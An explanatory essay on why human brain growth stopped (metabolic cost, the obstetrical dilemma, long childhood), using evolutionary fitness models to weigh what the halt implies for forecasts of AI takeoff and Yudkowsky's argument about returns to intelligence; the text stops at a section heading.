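# Why Human Intelligence Stopped Where It Did: Physiological Limits, Diminishing Returns and the AI Takeoff Debate

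## Human brain growth and why forecasters of AI argue about it

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Most of the difference arose in roughly the last three million years, among the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line). The growth then ended, and the brains of living people are on average somewhat smaller than those of people who lived tens of thousands of years ago.

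Biologists have asked since Darwin why the human brain grew, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) are also interested in why it stopped growing. If physical limits prevented a larger brain, the halt is little evidence of how useful intelligence beyond the human level would be. If additional intelligence had stopped being very useful, the halt might be a reason to expect less from machines that exceed the human level.

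### From 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull, the endocranial volume, from casts or CT scans. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) provides the averages in the table, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* provides the dates for *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. For comparison, the chimpanzee average is 405 cubic centimetres.

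| Hominin | When it lived | Mean volume (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| Dmanisi fossils, Georgia | about 1.9 million years ago | 640 | 5 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | species known from about 2 million years ago | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 |
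| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

Brain volume is usually given as about 450 cubic centimetres for australopithecines, early hominins that walked upright and had brains not much larger than an ape's, and about 1,350 for living people. The early averages come from a handful of skulls. Bodies also grew, but not enough to account for the change. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) put the australopithecine brain at about twice the size expected for the body and the modern human brain at more than five times.

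Brains did not grow in every hominin lineage. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 426 cubic centimetres. Researchers also disagree about the pace of growth. Tattersall and colleagues describe it as episodic and irregular, whereas Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species.

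Brain size is only a proxy for intelligence. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* points out that a cow's brain is well over a hundred times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no cleverer. This is partly because a large body needs more nerve tissue to run it, and partly because species pack their neurons differently. Primate neurons stay small as the brain grows, while rodent neurons get larger, so a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 45 kilograms. Toolmaking in the fossil record doesn't always match brain size either. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain the size of an ape's, and Tattersall and colleagues note that the first stone tools, made before about 2.8 million years ago, came with no matching increase in brain size.

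Among living people, brain volume and IQ are weakly correlated. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues pooled 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 (*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, 2022). Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 6 percent. Selective publication seems to have inflated the estimate slightly.

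A correlation among people whose brains differ modestly in size is not grounds for dismissing the threefold growth, because it cannot show what happens when a lineage triples its brain volume. Across species, larger brains do tend to have more neurons. Size is a fair guide to large differences between related species but a poor guide to small differences, so the drop from 1,499 to 1,330 cubic centimetres within *Homo sapiens* is not by itself evidence that people became less intelligent.

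### Energy, birth and childhood

Explanations of why the brain did not grow further usually name three limits.

The adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. The share is 3 to 4 percent in most mammals and about 8 percent in monkeys and apes, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* argues that the brain's energy use depends more on its number of neurons than on its size, so a brain with more neurons in the same space would still need more food. An ancestor with a larger brain had to find that food or use less energy for something else, such as growth or pregnancy.

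A baby's head has to pass through a pelvis also used for walking upright. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma and proposed that human babies get around it by growing more of their brains after birth. Human newborns have about 30 percent of their adult brain mass, against about 40 percent in chimpanzees, according to Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. The human fit between head and pelvis is the tightest of any living ape, though Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, find tighter fits in squirrel monkeys and bushbabies. Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, describes a rival explanation, that the mother's ability to supply energy determines when birth happens, rather than the width of her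 pelvis.

Large brains develop slowly. Gopnik (2020) reports in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies cannot support themselves until at least fifteen. During childhood, the brain's demand for glucose peaks at a rate equivalent to 66 percent of resting metabolism, and *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* finds that the body grows more slowly when this demand is high. Burkart and colleagues note that primates with bigger brains tend to have their first birth later, wait longer between births and have fewer offspring over a lifetime. A longer childhood also increases the risk of dying before reproducing.

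These three limits worked against a larger brain but did not necessarily make one impossible. Much of the later argument depends on how far changes elsewhere in the body or in the life cycle could have eased them.

### How biologists measure what a trait is worth

In evolutionary biology, *fitness* is the expected number of descendants that a heritable trait gives its bearer, relative to others in the population. It is not a measure of health or strength as such. "Expected" means averaged over luck, so if lightning kills a clever forager at twenty, that does not show that cleverness lowers fitness.

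The *marginal fitness value* of a trait is the fitness gained from having slightly more of it. For brain size, the gross value counts only the benefits of the extra tissue, while the net value subtracts the fitness lost because a larger brain needs more food, makes birth more dangerous and delays reproduction. The gross value is small if the extra tissue adds little cognitive ability, or if the extra ability leads to few additional surviving descendants.

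Selection enlarges a trait as long as the trait is heritable and its net marginal value is positive. When small changes in either direction no longer raise net fitness, the population has reached an *evolutionary equilibrium*. An extra cubic centimetre of brain then has no net value, but it might still bring in a good deal of food if its disadvantages cancel the gain. Equilibrium is also local, meaning that it concerns only small changes, so a brain of quite different design or size might do better without selection ever reaching it. Researchers often assume equilibrium rather than observe it. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the assumption as standard in behavioural ecology and life history theory, where it makes the mathematics manageable.

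To find out whether selection is still acting on a trait, biologists estimate the *selection gradient*, the change in relative fitness per unit of the trait. Relative fitness is an individual's fitness, in practice the number of surviving offspring, divided by the population average. Biologists plot this ratio against the trait and take the slope of the best-fitting line. The unit is usually one standard deviation. If a trait has a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the mean. A gradient of 0.01 means that individuals one standard deviation above the mean leave about 1 percent more offspring than average.

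How far the next generation shifts depends on inheritance as well. The *breeder's equation* gives the relation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average trait value of the individuals that reproduce minus the average of the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the slope that relates children's trait values to the average of their two parents. If it is 1, children match their parents on average, and if it is 0, they average the population mean. R, the response, is the change in the population average over one generation. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives the equation from that slope. If the parents exceed the old average by S, their children can be expected to exceed it by h² times S.

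Macmillan's *Genetically Variable Traits Change in Response to Selection* gives the example of a dairy herd that averages 80 litres of milk. The farmer breeds from cows that average 120, so S is 40 litres. If heritability is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 40 = 12 litres, and the next generation averages 92. The other 28 litres of the parents' advantage came from feed, luck and other factors that do not pass reliably to offspring.

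Natural selection is normally far weaker than a farmer's selective breeding, but it acts over more time. If a trait is measured in standard deviations, the selection differential equals the selection gradient, so the response per generation is heritability times the gradient. With a gradient of 0.01 and a heritability of 0.5, the average rises by 0.005 standard deviations per generation. Hardly any field study could detect that change, but if both numbers held steady, the average would rise by one standard deviation in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years if a generation is 25 years.

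When a trait stays the same for tens of thousands of years, its average net selection gradient may be very close to zero. The population may instead lack heritable variation in the right direction, or something else, such as a steady supply of harmful mutations, may undo each generation's gain. The breeder's equation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Because it includes only the net gradient, it also can't show whether a near-zero gradient results from large disadvantages or small benefits.

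### What takeoff means

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or the speed of that change. Forecasts of how long it will take range from days to decades, mainly because AI systems can do AI research. A better system may help build a still better one, so the speed of takeoff depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

Suppose that improvement comes in rounds and that the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If each round adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, ten rounds add about 260 points, and the gains are still growing. The two cases differ only in the return, meaning how much further improvement a given amount of added ability makes possible. Real progress also depends on computing hardware,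 money and the time that experiments take, any of which could slow growth in the second case or speed it up in the first. Still, a forecaster who thinks that intelligence above the human level brings large returns will tend to expect a faster takeoff than one who thinks that those returns soon diminish.

Evidence about intelligence far above the human level is hard to find. Human evolution is an attractive substitute because it is the one natural process known to have raised general intelligence as far as ours, over a very long time and under constant testing by survival and reproduction. The substitute is imperfect because selection rewarded leaving descendants rather than making discoveries, and because machines don't have to fit through a birth canal. Still, the halt in brain growth seems at first to show how much a little more intelligence was worth.

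The debate is difficult partly because people use "diminishing returns" to mean more than one thing. Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that he doubted brain function had an absolute ceiling like the one physics sets for speed, and thought diminishing returns more likely. He meant that as a brain grows, wiring takes up more of the space and signals have farther to travel, so additional tissue and energy improve performance less. That could be true even if a cleverer ancestor would have left many more descendants, and it could be true of neurons but not of computer chips.

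Human intelligence may have stopped rising because the body could not support a better brain, even though more intelligence would still have brought large gains. Or the gains may have shrunk until the benefits of a little more intelligence no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

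## The argument that the body, not shrinking gains, stopped human intelligence

Writers who expect AI to go far beyond human ability usually prefer the first explanation, that the body got in the way. Most of them give the argument in a sentence or two. In full it has five steps:

1. Hominin brains grew for about three million years and then stopped growing.
2. Skull size, birth and the brain's energy use are enough to explain why they stopped.
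3. So the halt is not evidence that more intelligence had stopped being useful.
4. Machines do not have skulls, births or a forager's food supply.
5. So machines may become far more intelligent than people.

The web page *plenty of room above us* gives a typical short version of the argument. It describes human intelligence as a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that evolution left where it did partly because neurons fire slowly and a skull has to fit through a primate's birth canal. *Human-level is not the limit*, a popular introduction to the subject, adds that an AI could be the size of a warehouse, and that humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked, which is no reason to think we are close to the best design.

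Some proponents argue that, on an evolutionary timescale, people built civilisations almost as soon as some of them were clever enough. Our intelligence is then probably close to the minimum a civilisation needs, and it would be a coincidence if it were also close to the possible or useful maximum. This is a fair reason to doubt that there is a ceiling exactly at our level, but it doesn't rule out a gradual decline in the value of added intelligence that began long before humans and continues beyond our level.

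The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel oppose step 4, and both have used the constraints on evolved intelligence to cast doubt on the risks of AI. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that these constraints apply to organic brains but need not apply to artificial ones.

Signal speed is a good example. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, which is one reason large brains are inefficient. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and *plenty of room above us* puts machine signals at about four million times that speed. A nerve signal therefore needs 2 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, while a machine signal can cross a 100-metre hall in a third of a microsecond.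 A machine could be enormous before delay limited it as much as it limits a brain. Still, large computers have limits of their own, such as heat and the time it takes to move data, so step 4 is true of birth canals but not of limits in general.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Two conclusions are easy to confuse here. The weak one, step 3, is that we can't infer from the halt whether more intelligence would have been useful, because brains would have stopped growing either way. The strong one is that returns stay high above the human level, so a much more intelligent machine could do much more than we can. Step 5 is only interesting if something like the strong conclusion is true.

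Suppose a forecaster initially thinks the gains from intelligence are equally likely to flatten near the human level or to stay high. Suppose also that brains were certain to stop growing if the gains flatten, and had a 90 percent chance of stopping because of the body's limits if the gains stay high. Learning that brains did stop growing should then raise the forecaster's probability of flattening only slightly, from 50 percent to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent. If the body's limits were so loose that they had only a 10 percent chance of stopping brain growth, the probability of flattening should rise to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent.

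The weak conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on step 2. To support that conclusion, the limits in step 2 must have been severe enough to stop brain growth even if cleverer ancestors would otherwise have left many more descendants. Showing that a larger brain made birth more dangerous or required more food is not enough. A limit that holds a trait below the value it would otherwise reach is a *binding constraint*. The main reply to the argument is that natural selection can loosen such constraints, though with drawbacks.

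The example also shows that the weak conclusion cannot support the strong one. Even if the body was certain to stop brain growth in either case, the forecaster stays at 50 percent, because losing a reason to expect diminishing returns is not evidence that returns are large.

Forecasts of a fast takeoff need an even more specific claim, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). According to this thesis, within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that they can design. The width of the birth canal is not evidence for or against this thesis.

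### What exactly stopped the brain

The birth canal, which short versions of the argument usually blame, limits the size of a newborn's head, when the brain is still far from its adult size. An essay in the science review Inference argues that once the pelvis could widen no further, selection for larger adult brains would have forced mothers to give birth earlier. It adds that preterm birth is a leading cause of infant death, which suggests that birth could not move much earlier. But a child's brain can also grow more after birth. The birth canal can therefore explain the size of the adult brain only in combination with the demands of feeding a growing brain and of a longer childhood.

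Other explanations do not involve the birth canal. Scientific American considers what would happen if evolution or surgeons solved the problem of birth, then discusses the physics of neurons. In *Whence Better Brains?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the magazine on diminishing returns from extra brain cells and suggests that high IQs brought large advantages only in the recent era of cheap energy.

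These explanations concern different quantities. The *cognitive return on brain tissue* is how much added brain tissue raises cognitive ability. The *fitness return on cognition* is how much added cognitive ability raises fitness. Laughlin's point about wiring and signals concerns only the cognitive return on brain tissue. If long wiring stopped the brain, then the body and diminishing returns were both responsible, and the usual debate is wrong to treat them as alternatives. A machine might escape that kind of diminishing return, but not a fall in the usefulness of intelligence itself.

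### Support from living people

The strong conclusion needs evidence other than the halt itself. In a discussion at Econlib (2013), an economics website, one participant argued that intelligence varies among people with brain size and with the number of neurons devoted to particular tasks, so a mind with ten times as many neurons should be far beyond the human range.

This is a very long extrapolation from a weak relationship. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 points higher on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, and this slope may not hold at ten times the size. The relationship may not even be causal. Yudkowsky, who uses a correlation of about 0.3, warns that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could affect both brain size and IQ. He also notes that some people already have brains 25 percent larger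 than average, so an increase of that size doesn't produce superintelligence by itself. The mathematician John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme ability, did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size.

Human weaknesses are somewhat better evidence. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although the brain has around 100 billion neurons and a pocket calculator does it instantly. Yudkowsky takes many such failures as a sign that human thinking is far from the best possible design. They do show that a mind could outperform us on particular tasks. It is harder to say how much that would help it in science or engineering.

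### Inferring returns from the size of the brain

Yudkowsky's paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the most detailed treatment of what hominin evolution implies for AI. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he argues that evolution would have produced humans much sooner if an australopithecine brain had only needed enlarging.

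He then borrows a rule from economics. An investor who divides money among several projects does best when the last dollar earns the same in each, because otherwise moving a dollar would bring a gain. Natural selection should divide the body's energy in roughly the same way. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which the brain and the immune system can both use. At an evolutionary equilibrium, therefore:

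fitness gained from one more unit of energy in the brain = fitness gained from one more unit of energy in the immune system

If extra energy did more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, individuals who used more energy for immunity would leave more descendants, and the population would shift until extra energy was equally useful in both. So when the brain stopped growing, more energy for it would still have brought a gross benefit, equal to what the same energy would have brought elsewhere in the body.

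Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. Selection could then favor a smaller brain, which frees energy for other uses, or a brain that uses even more energy than before, because each unit of energy now produces more thinking. In Yudkowsky's analogy for the first outcome, someone whose rooms are already bright enough buys more efficient light bulbs and gets a lower electricity bill. Likewise, an ancestor who could already outwit any deer would gain nothing from outwitting deer more thoroughly, so better algorithms would lead to a smaller brain.

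Yudkowsky compares the growth of hominin brains to the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper or more efficient lighting leads people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total. He concludes that while the brain was growing, more brain tissue must have significantly improved cognition, and better cognition must have significantly improved fitness.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the benefits of thinking level off. Suppose that cognition, c, equals the energy the brain uses multiplied by its efficiency, and that a unit of energy is worth one unit of fitness elsewhere in the body. The table shows the brain energy use that maximises net fitness before and after efficiency doubles.

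| Fitness benefit of cognition | Best energy use before | Best energy use after |
|---|---|---|
| 20√c | 100 | 200 |
| 100 ln c | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 − 10,000/c | 100 | 71 |

In all three rows, each additional unit of cognition is worth less than the one before, but with the square root the brain still doubles its energy use. So brain growth is evidence against sharply diminishing returns of the kind in the last row, but is compatible with mildly diminishing ones. Yudkowsky claims no more than this. He says that the fourfold difference from chimpanzees, by his figure, is very little evidence of how large the returns are.

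Brains could also grow for reasons other than better algorithms. If food became easier to find, so that a unit of energy was worth half as much for other uses, the brain in the first row would grow from 100 units to 400 with no improvement in efficiency. A new environment in which cleverness was more useful would have a similar effect.

Despite these doubts, he is still right that the path from australopithecines to humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. This counts against models in which each equal step in ability requires many times more hardware than the last.

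### Did selection get less for its effort?

Yudkowsky also asks whether each improvement required more natural selection as hominins became cleverer. If it did, he argues, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from australopithecines to *Homo erectus*, but no such slowdown occurred. He anticipates the objection that these species are arbitrary markers and that nobody knows how much cognition improved at each step. He replies, admitting that this is partly hand-waving, that throat anatomy, tools, campfires and brain size all seem to have changed at a steady or moderately rising rate.

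He adds that steeply diminishing returns would have given other species time to catch up. Chimpanzees should have reached a simple protolanguage while hominins spent ages developing complex grammar. Millions of species are poisonous, he points out, and none has poison that dominates the rest. But humans had near competitors, Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, as recently as 50,000 years ago, so our present isolation may be largely due to extinction. Those species were close relatives that shared most of our evolutionary history, however, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees still needs explaining.

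A more serious difficulty is that time is a poor measure of selection. Hominins who lived by their wits probably competed over intelligence more than their ancestors did. If selection on the brain became far stronger after *Homo erectus*, steady progress could conceal falling returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, perhaps a great deal, and answers with two formulas from population genetics. If a new mutation raises fitness by a small fraction s, in a population of N individuals, then approximately:

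probability that it spreads to everyone = 2s

generations it takes to do so = 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to nearly 220,000 years. So if improvements to the brain had begun to bring only tiny advantages, most would have disappeared by chance and the rest would have spread very slowly. Since the brain did keep evolving, Yudkowsky infers that the advantage from each mutation cannot have fallen very far.

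The formulas set a minimum for fitness gains, not cognitive gains. Yudkowsky himself names the main exception, runaway sexual selection. If everyone competes for the cleverest mate, a slight edge in intelligence can bring a large advantage in offspring. A machine that works on protein folding has no such advantage from being slightly better, so returns of this kind would not carry over to AI.

The formulas also describe a single new mutation. When many genetic variants affect a trait, the average can shift through small changes in how common each variant is, even if no variant brings much advantage or spreads to everyone. The breeder's equation describes this kind of change. The minimum advantage each variant must bring may therefore be much lower than Yudkowsky's calculation suggests.

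Even without these problems, his evidence comes from the period when brains were growing, so it shows that more intelligence was a net benefit on the way to our level. The strong conclusion requires extending the trend past the point where it visibly stopped in our species.

### Yudkowsky's doubts about the halt

Yudkowsky is more tentative about why human intelligence stopped increasing than the short versions of the argument are. He thinks difficult childbirth adequately explains why there are no superintelligent mutants with heads three times the normal size, even if such heads would produce superintelligence. But he doubts that it prevented heads from growing 5 percent larger, since some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. He adds that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Average fossil brain sizes support this if the comparison is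 with living people, but Pleistocene members of our own species are better evidence for his point, because their brains were larger still.

He concludes that there has probably been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. This concession is awkward for the constraint argument. If childbirth was not limiting head size, something else made a slightly larger brain not worth having. There could have been another drawback, such as higher energy use, or the benefit could have been small.

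A commenter in the online discussion of the paper thought it had conceded too much. Head size depends partly on chance and environment, and a mother's death is a far greater loss than a slightly less clever child, so selection should keep the average head well below the size at which birth becomes deadly. In a population at the limit, deaths in childbirth would be fairly rare but far from unknown, as they were before modern medicine. The commenter has a point, because the survival of mothers whose babies have large heads shows that a large head is often safe, but it doesn't show how many more mothers would die if the average rose.

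Yudkowsky goes further in a footnote, where he considers it plausible that recent gains in the brain's efficiency have reduced its total energy use, as in the last row of the table. People would not necessarily have become less intelligent, since a more efficient brain can do the same work at a smaller size. But the reduction would imply that either the fitness return on cognition or the cognitive return on brain tissue had levelled off considerably. Brain size alone cannot show which. A very intelligent person can still have few children. Von Neumann, for example, had only one.

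Another commenter called this reasoning circular. They argued that we have no measure of fitness in these populations apart from brain size, so the conclusion that returns levelled off follows only if one defines fitness in terms of brain size.

This is logically wrong. Fitness is defined without reference to brain size, and Yudkowsky infers returns from brain size by separately assuming that selection keeps the body near an equilibrium. That assumption could be false. If people with larger brains had left many more children throughout the period when brains stayed the same size or shrank, the inference would fail.

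The objection is much stronger as a point about evidence. The same skull measurements are both what the returns are supposed to explain and the only evidence of those returns. A shrinking brain is consistent with returns levelling off, but also with scarcer food, smaller bodies or more dangerous births. To infer that returns levelled off, one would first need to know that efficiency had improved and that the biological constraints on brain size had stayed about the same. The problem applies equally to the period of growth, where Yudkowsky treats larger brains as a sign of large returns.

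The commenter also believed that the most important developments in our genus came while brain size was not increasing. If that is right, brain size is a poor guide to cognitive progress before and after the halt. Yudkowsky could accept much of this, since he gives most of the credit to better algorithms, but his inferences from brain size would be weaker. A count of surviving children by brain size would be a far more direct test, but nobody has that data for the people who lived when the brain stopped growing.

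## How a fixed limit, a rising cost and a flattening benefit differ

Most arguments about the halt lack counts of children, so they start from brain size and assume that selection had settled near an optimum. A simple model shows how much we can learn this way. Yudkowsky's rule about equal returns on energy in the brain and the immune system is a verbal version of that model.

### The optimum with and without a limit

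Let x be brain size in litres. Net fitness, W, is the benefit of a brain of that size minus its cost:

W(x) = B(x) − C(x)

B(x) is the gross fitness gained from the brain, and C(x) is the fitness lost to feeding it, to difficult births and to a long childhood. Both are measured in relative fitness.

Selection acts on small differences, so the slopes of these curves matter more than their heights. B′(x) is the marginal benefit, the gross fitness gained per litre of added brain when the brain is already x litres. C′(x) is the marginal cost, the fitness lost per added litre. If B′ is 0.10, another ten cubic centimetres (a hundredth of a litre) bring a gross gain of 0.001, or 0.1 percent more offspring. Selection enlarges the brain while B′ is greater than C′ and shrinks it while C′ is greater than B′. It therefore settles where

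B′(x) = C′(x)

This point is stable only if marginal cost overtakes marginal benefit as the brain grows. That can happen because the cost rises, the benefit falls, or both.

The economist David Friedman describes the same balance in words in *Why isn’t Everyone a Genius?*. A population can stay close to an optimum that is itself moving, so humans could be near equilibrium even though, as one reader objected, hominin brains have been growing for at least three million years. If a standard deviation is roughly a tenth of the average, brain size could triple in about 60,000 years at the slow rate in the earlier example, one standard deviation in about 5,000 years. The actual tripling took around fifty times as long, so selection probably had time to keep up with slow changes in costs and benefits. Equilibrium is therefore plausible for most of the period, though this doesn't prove it.

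Now suppose that no brain can exceed L litres, perhaps because a larger one would not fit through the birth canal. If B′ is still greater than C′ at that size, the brain grows to L and stops there. The gap between the two is the *shadow price* of the limit, written λ (lambda):

B′(L) = C′(L) + λ

The shadow price is the fitness the population would gain, per litre, if the limit rose slightly and raising it did not itself reduce fitness. If the brain stops growing before it reaches L, the limit is not binding, so its shadow price is zero and the equation is the same as before.

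Many limits can move, but moving them lowers fitness. A wider pelvis, for instance, might make walking less efficient. Let m be how many litres the limit moves, and K(m) the fitness lost by moving it that far. The marginal loss is K′(m), and selection moves the limit as long as λ is greater than K′(m).

Suppose the shadow price is 0.08. Room for another ten cubic centimetres of brain is then worth 0.0008 in fitness. If K′ starts at 0.20, that room costs 0.002 and the limit stays where it is. If K′ starts at 0.05, the room costs only 0.0005, so the limit begins to move, and it keeps moving until the shadow price and the marginal cost are equal. At that point

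B′(x) = C′(x) + K′(m)

If selection can move a limit through some trade-off, the limit is one more cost of having a larger brain. A hard limit is the extreme case, in which no trade-off available to selection would move it.

Subtracting costs from benefits is a simplification. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* distinguishes trade-offs in which the components of fitness add from those in which they multiply. Survival and reproduction often multiply. If a larger brain raises the number of offspring per adult by 10 percent but lowers the chance of reaching adulthood by 10 percent, fitness changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a 1 percent loss. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the same conditions hold for proportional changes. When the changes are small, the difference between adding and multiplying hardly matters.

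### Three brains that stop at 1.4 litres

The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy, whereas life-history models such as *A model for brain life history evolution* use some values estimated from data. In each row of the table, the brain stops growing at 1.4 litres, a little above the present human average. The last column gives the size at which it would stop if each unit of brain reduced fitness by half as much.

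| What stops the brain | B′ | C′ | Shadow price | Size (litres) | Size if C′ halves (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rising cost | 0.10 | 0.10x/1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Flattening benefit | 0.07/x | 0.05 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

With the fixed limit, an extra litre would add five times as much fitness as it costs, but there is no room for it. With the rising cost, the marginal benefit of extra tissue stays the same, but the marginal cost rises from 0.05 at 0.7 litres to 0.10 at 1.4. With the flattening benefit, the marginal cost stays the same, but the marginal benefit falls from 0.10 at 0.7 litres to 0.05 at 1.4.

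Suppose food becomes easier to find and C′ halves. With the fixed limit, the brain stays at 1.4 litres and the shadow price rises to 0.09. With the rising cost, the new optimum satisfies 0.05x/1.4 = 0.10, which gives x = 2.8 litres. With the flattening benefit, it satisfies 0.07/x = 0.025, which also gives 2.8 litres.

So a fall in costs can distinguish a fixed limit from the other two explanations, but it cannot distinguish those two from each other. This is not an accident of the numbers. Suppose that marginal cost rises in proportion to x^γ and marginal benefit falls in proportion to x^−β, so that γ (gamma) and β (beta) measure how steep the two curves are. When the cost halves, the best brain size is multiplied by

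2^(1/(β + γ))

The response depends only on the sum of β and γ. Halving the cost therefore doubles the brain's size under the rising cost (γ = 1, β = 0), under the flattening benefit (γ = 0, β = 1), and when β and γ are both one half. Doubling the benefit instead does not distinguish these cases either, because only the ratio of benefit to cost matters.

The formula also shows that a fixed limit differs from a rising cost only in degree. If γ is 10 and the benefit does not flatten, halving the cost enlarges the brain only from 1.4 to 1.5 litres. Because early hominin fossils are so scarce, researchers could easily mistake such a steep cost for a fixed limit.

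To tell a rising cost from a flattening benefit, someone would have to measure the cost separately, in units of fitness. Marginal benefit (B′) equals marginal cost (C′) at each optimum, so measuring the marginal cost before and after the change would also give the marginal benefit at both sizes. With the rising cost, both measurements would be 0.10, at 1.4 litres and at 2.8, because the brain would have grown until the reduced marginal cost had risen back to its original level. The marginal benefit would therefore not have fallen. With the flattening benefit, the measurements would be 0.05 and 0.025, so the marginal benefit would have halved.

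Economists have a similar problem separating supply from demand. A change in supply, such as a good harvest, helps them work out the demand curve because they can see both the price of grain and how much people buy. Fossil skulls show brain size, which corresponds to the quantity bought, but they don't show anything that corresponds to the price.

### Cheaper energy in other animals

Comparisons among other vertebrates offer a rough test of how energy affects brain size, which nobody can test by experiment in hominins. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, reviewed studies of how brain size varies with the supply of energy and the demands on it. In several groups of mammals, species that eat fruit or animals have larger brains than species that graze or browse, even after allowing for body size. A comparison of 1,104 mammal species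 found smaller brains in those that hibernate. Migratory birds have smaller brains than sedentary ones, and the farther a species flies, the smaller its brain tends to be.

Help with raising young also seems to matter, if it is reliable. Mammals whose fathers help have larger brains, but the review finds no such effect of help from other group members. Their help tends to vary with the food supply and their own chances to breed.

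These patterns are hard to explain if most vertebrate brains are at a fixed limit on size. They are much less useful for deciding between a rising cost and a flattening benefit, since either would produce them. They are also mostly correlations. A fruit eater may have more use for a good memory than a grazer, so its diet may change the benefit of a large brain as well as the cost. Heldstab and colleagues warn that most comparative methods can show only that traits evolved together, and that causes and consequences often feed back on each other.

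Body temperature raises the same difficulty. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, tested whether differences in cost explain why some classes of vertebrates have much larger brains than others. According to *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025), a summary of the study by the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, species that keep their bodies warm can usually sustain larger brains because brains work more efficiently when warm. But a more efficient brain may also get more thinking out of each gram of tissue. Warmth could then both raise the marginal benefit of a larger brain and make it easier to sustain, and the comparison would not separate these two effects.

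A fixed limit can also apply to energy rather than size. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* points out that an animal cannot cut the energy supply to its brain during a famine, and argues that brain size is presumably limited by the supply the animal can sustain. Suppose the leanest season provides enough energy for exactly 1.4 litres of brain. If each litre then needed half as much energy, the same season could support 2.8 litres. Brain growth after such a change would therefore rule out a fixed limit on volume, such as a birth canal that cannot widen, but not a fixed energy budget.

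Breeding experiments come closer to measuring the drawbacks and benefits of larger brains separately. Researchers have bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for larger or smaller brains. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, females from the large-brained lines grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. The experiment found no sign that they compensated by being more inclined to feed or digesting food more efficiently than small-brained females. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* reports that large-brained males had an advantage in a task that required learning where to find a mate.

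The experiments show that a larger brain can have both a cost and a benefit in the same species. They don't yet provide B′ and C′, because they measured growth and success in a learning task rather than the number of surviving offspring. They also compared only two brain sizes, which gives a single difference. Researchers would need at least a third size to find out whether the marginal cost is rising or the marginal benefit is falling.

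### A small gain is not a shrinking gain

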